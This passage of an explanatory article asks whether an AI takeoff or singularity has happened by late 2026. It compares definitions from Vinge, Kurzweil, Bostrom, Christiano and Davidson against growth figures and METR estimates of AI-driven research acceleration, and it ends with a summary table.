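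The comparison with mathematics is a good reason to expect AI to become very good at research, but a weaker reason to expect research to go fifty times as fast. Checking a proof takes little computing power, whereas checking an idea for training a large model may require training one. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during its investigation and wasn't confident in the conclusion.

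Whether the loop will run away depends on whether AI's ability to find ideas grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Someone who expects a runaway loop could predict that by the end of 2027 METR will estimate, with the same index and baseline, that progress at Anthropic is at least four times as fast as before October 2025. An estimate still near two times would support Naam's view.

### The same facts under each definition

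Economic growth is the clearest evidence against the claims, because the world economy is still growing at its usual rate. Even the future that Clark described in October would fall short of the main thresholds. Asianet Newsable reports that he presented an extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario in which American output rises from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, which is growth of about 9% a year over four years. That would probably meet the productivity threshold that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues proposed, but it is less than half of Nordhaus's 20% and less than a third of Davidson's 30%. Output would also not double within the four years, so the scenario would not yet count as even a slow takeoff under Christiano's test.

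Altman wrote in 2025 that takeoff had started. Bostrom defines takeoff as the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, so Altman would be right on that definition if Chen and colleagues are right that AI has already reached human level. Marcus and LeCun use standards under which AI has not reached that level.

The table gives the position in late November 2026:

| Definition | Requirement | Relevant facts | Has it happened? |
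|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1993) | Intelligence greater than human | AI surpasses most people at much mathematics and programming, but cannot learn continually | Arguable, because the standard is vague |
| Vinge (2010) | Superiority in every intellectual and creative dimension | Clear gaps remain | No |
| Kurzweil (2005) | A year's new computers with a billion times the power of all human brains | Even on his own schedule, a dollar in 2030 buys a ten-millionth of the computing required | No |
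| Kurzweil (2024) | People's brains connected to the cloud | People have not merged with AI | No |
| Growth (Davidson) | World output growing by more than 30% a year | Growth of about 3% | No |
| Takeoff (Bostrom) | A passage from human level to superintelligence | No agreement on whether AI has reached human level | It may have started, but is not complete |
| Takeoff (Christiano) | World output doubling in one year, with or without an earlier doubling in four | Neither has occurred | No |
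| Research acceleration (Anthropic) | A sustained doubling of the pace of progress, attributable to AI | About twice the old pace, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI | Borderline |
| Full recursive self-improvement | AI that builds its successor without human help | People still direct the research | No |
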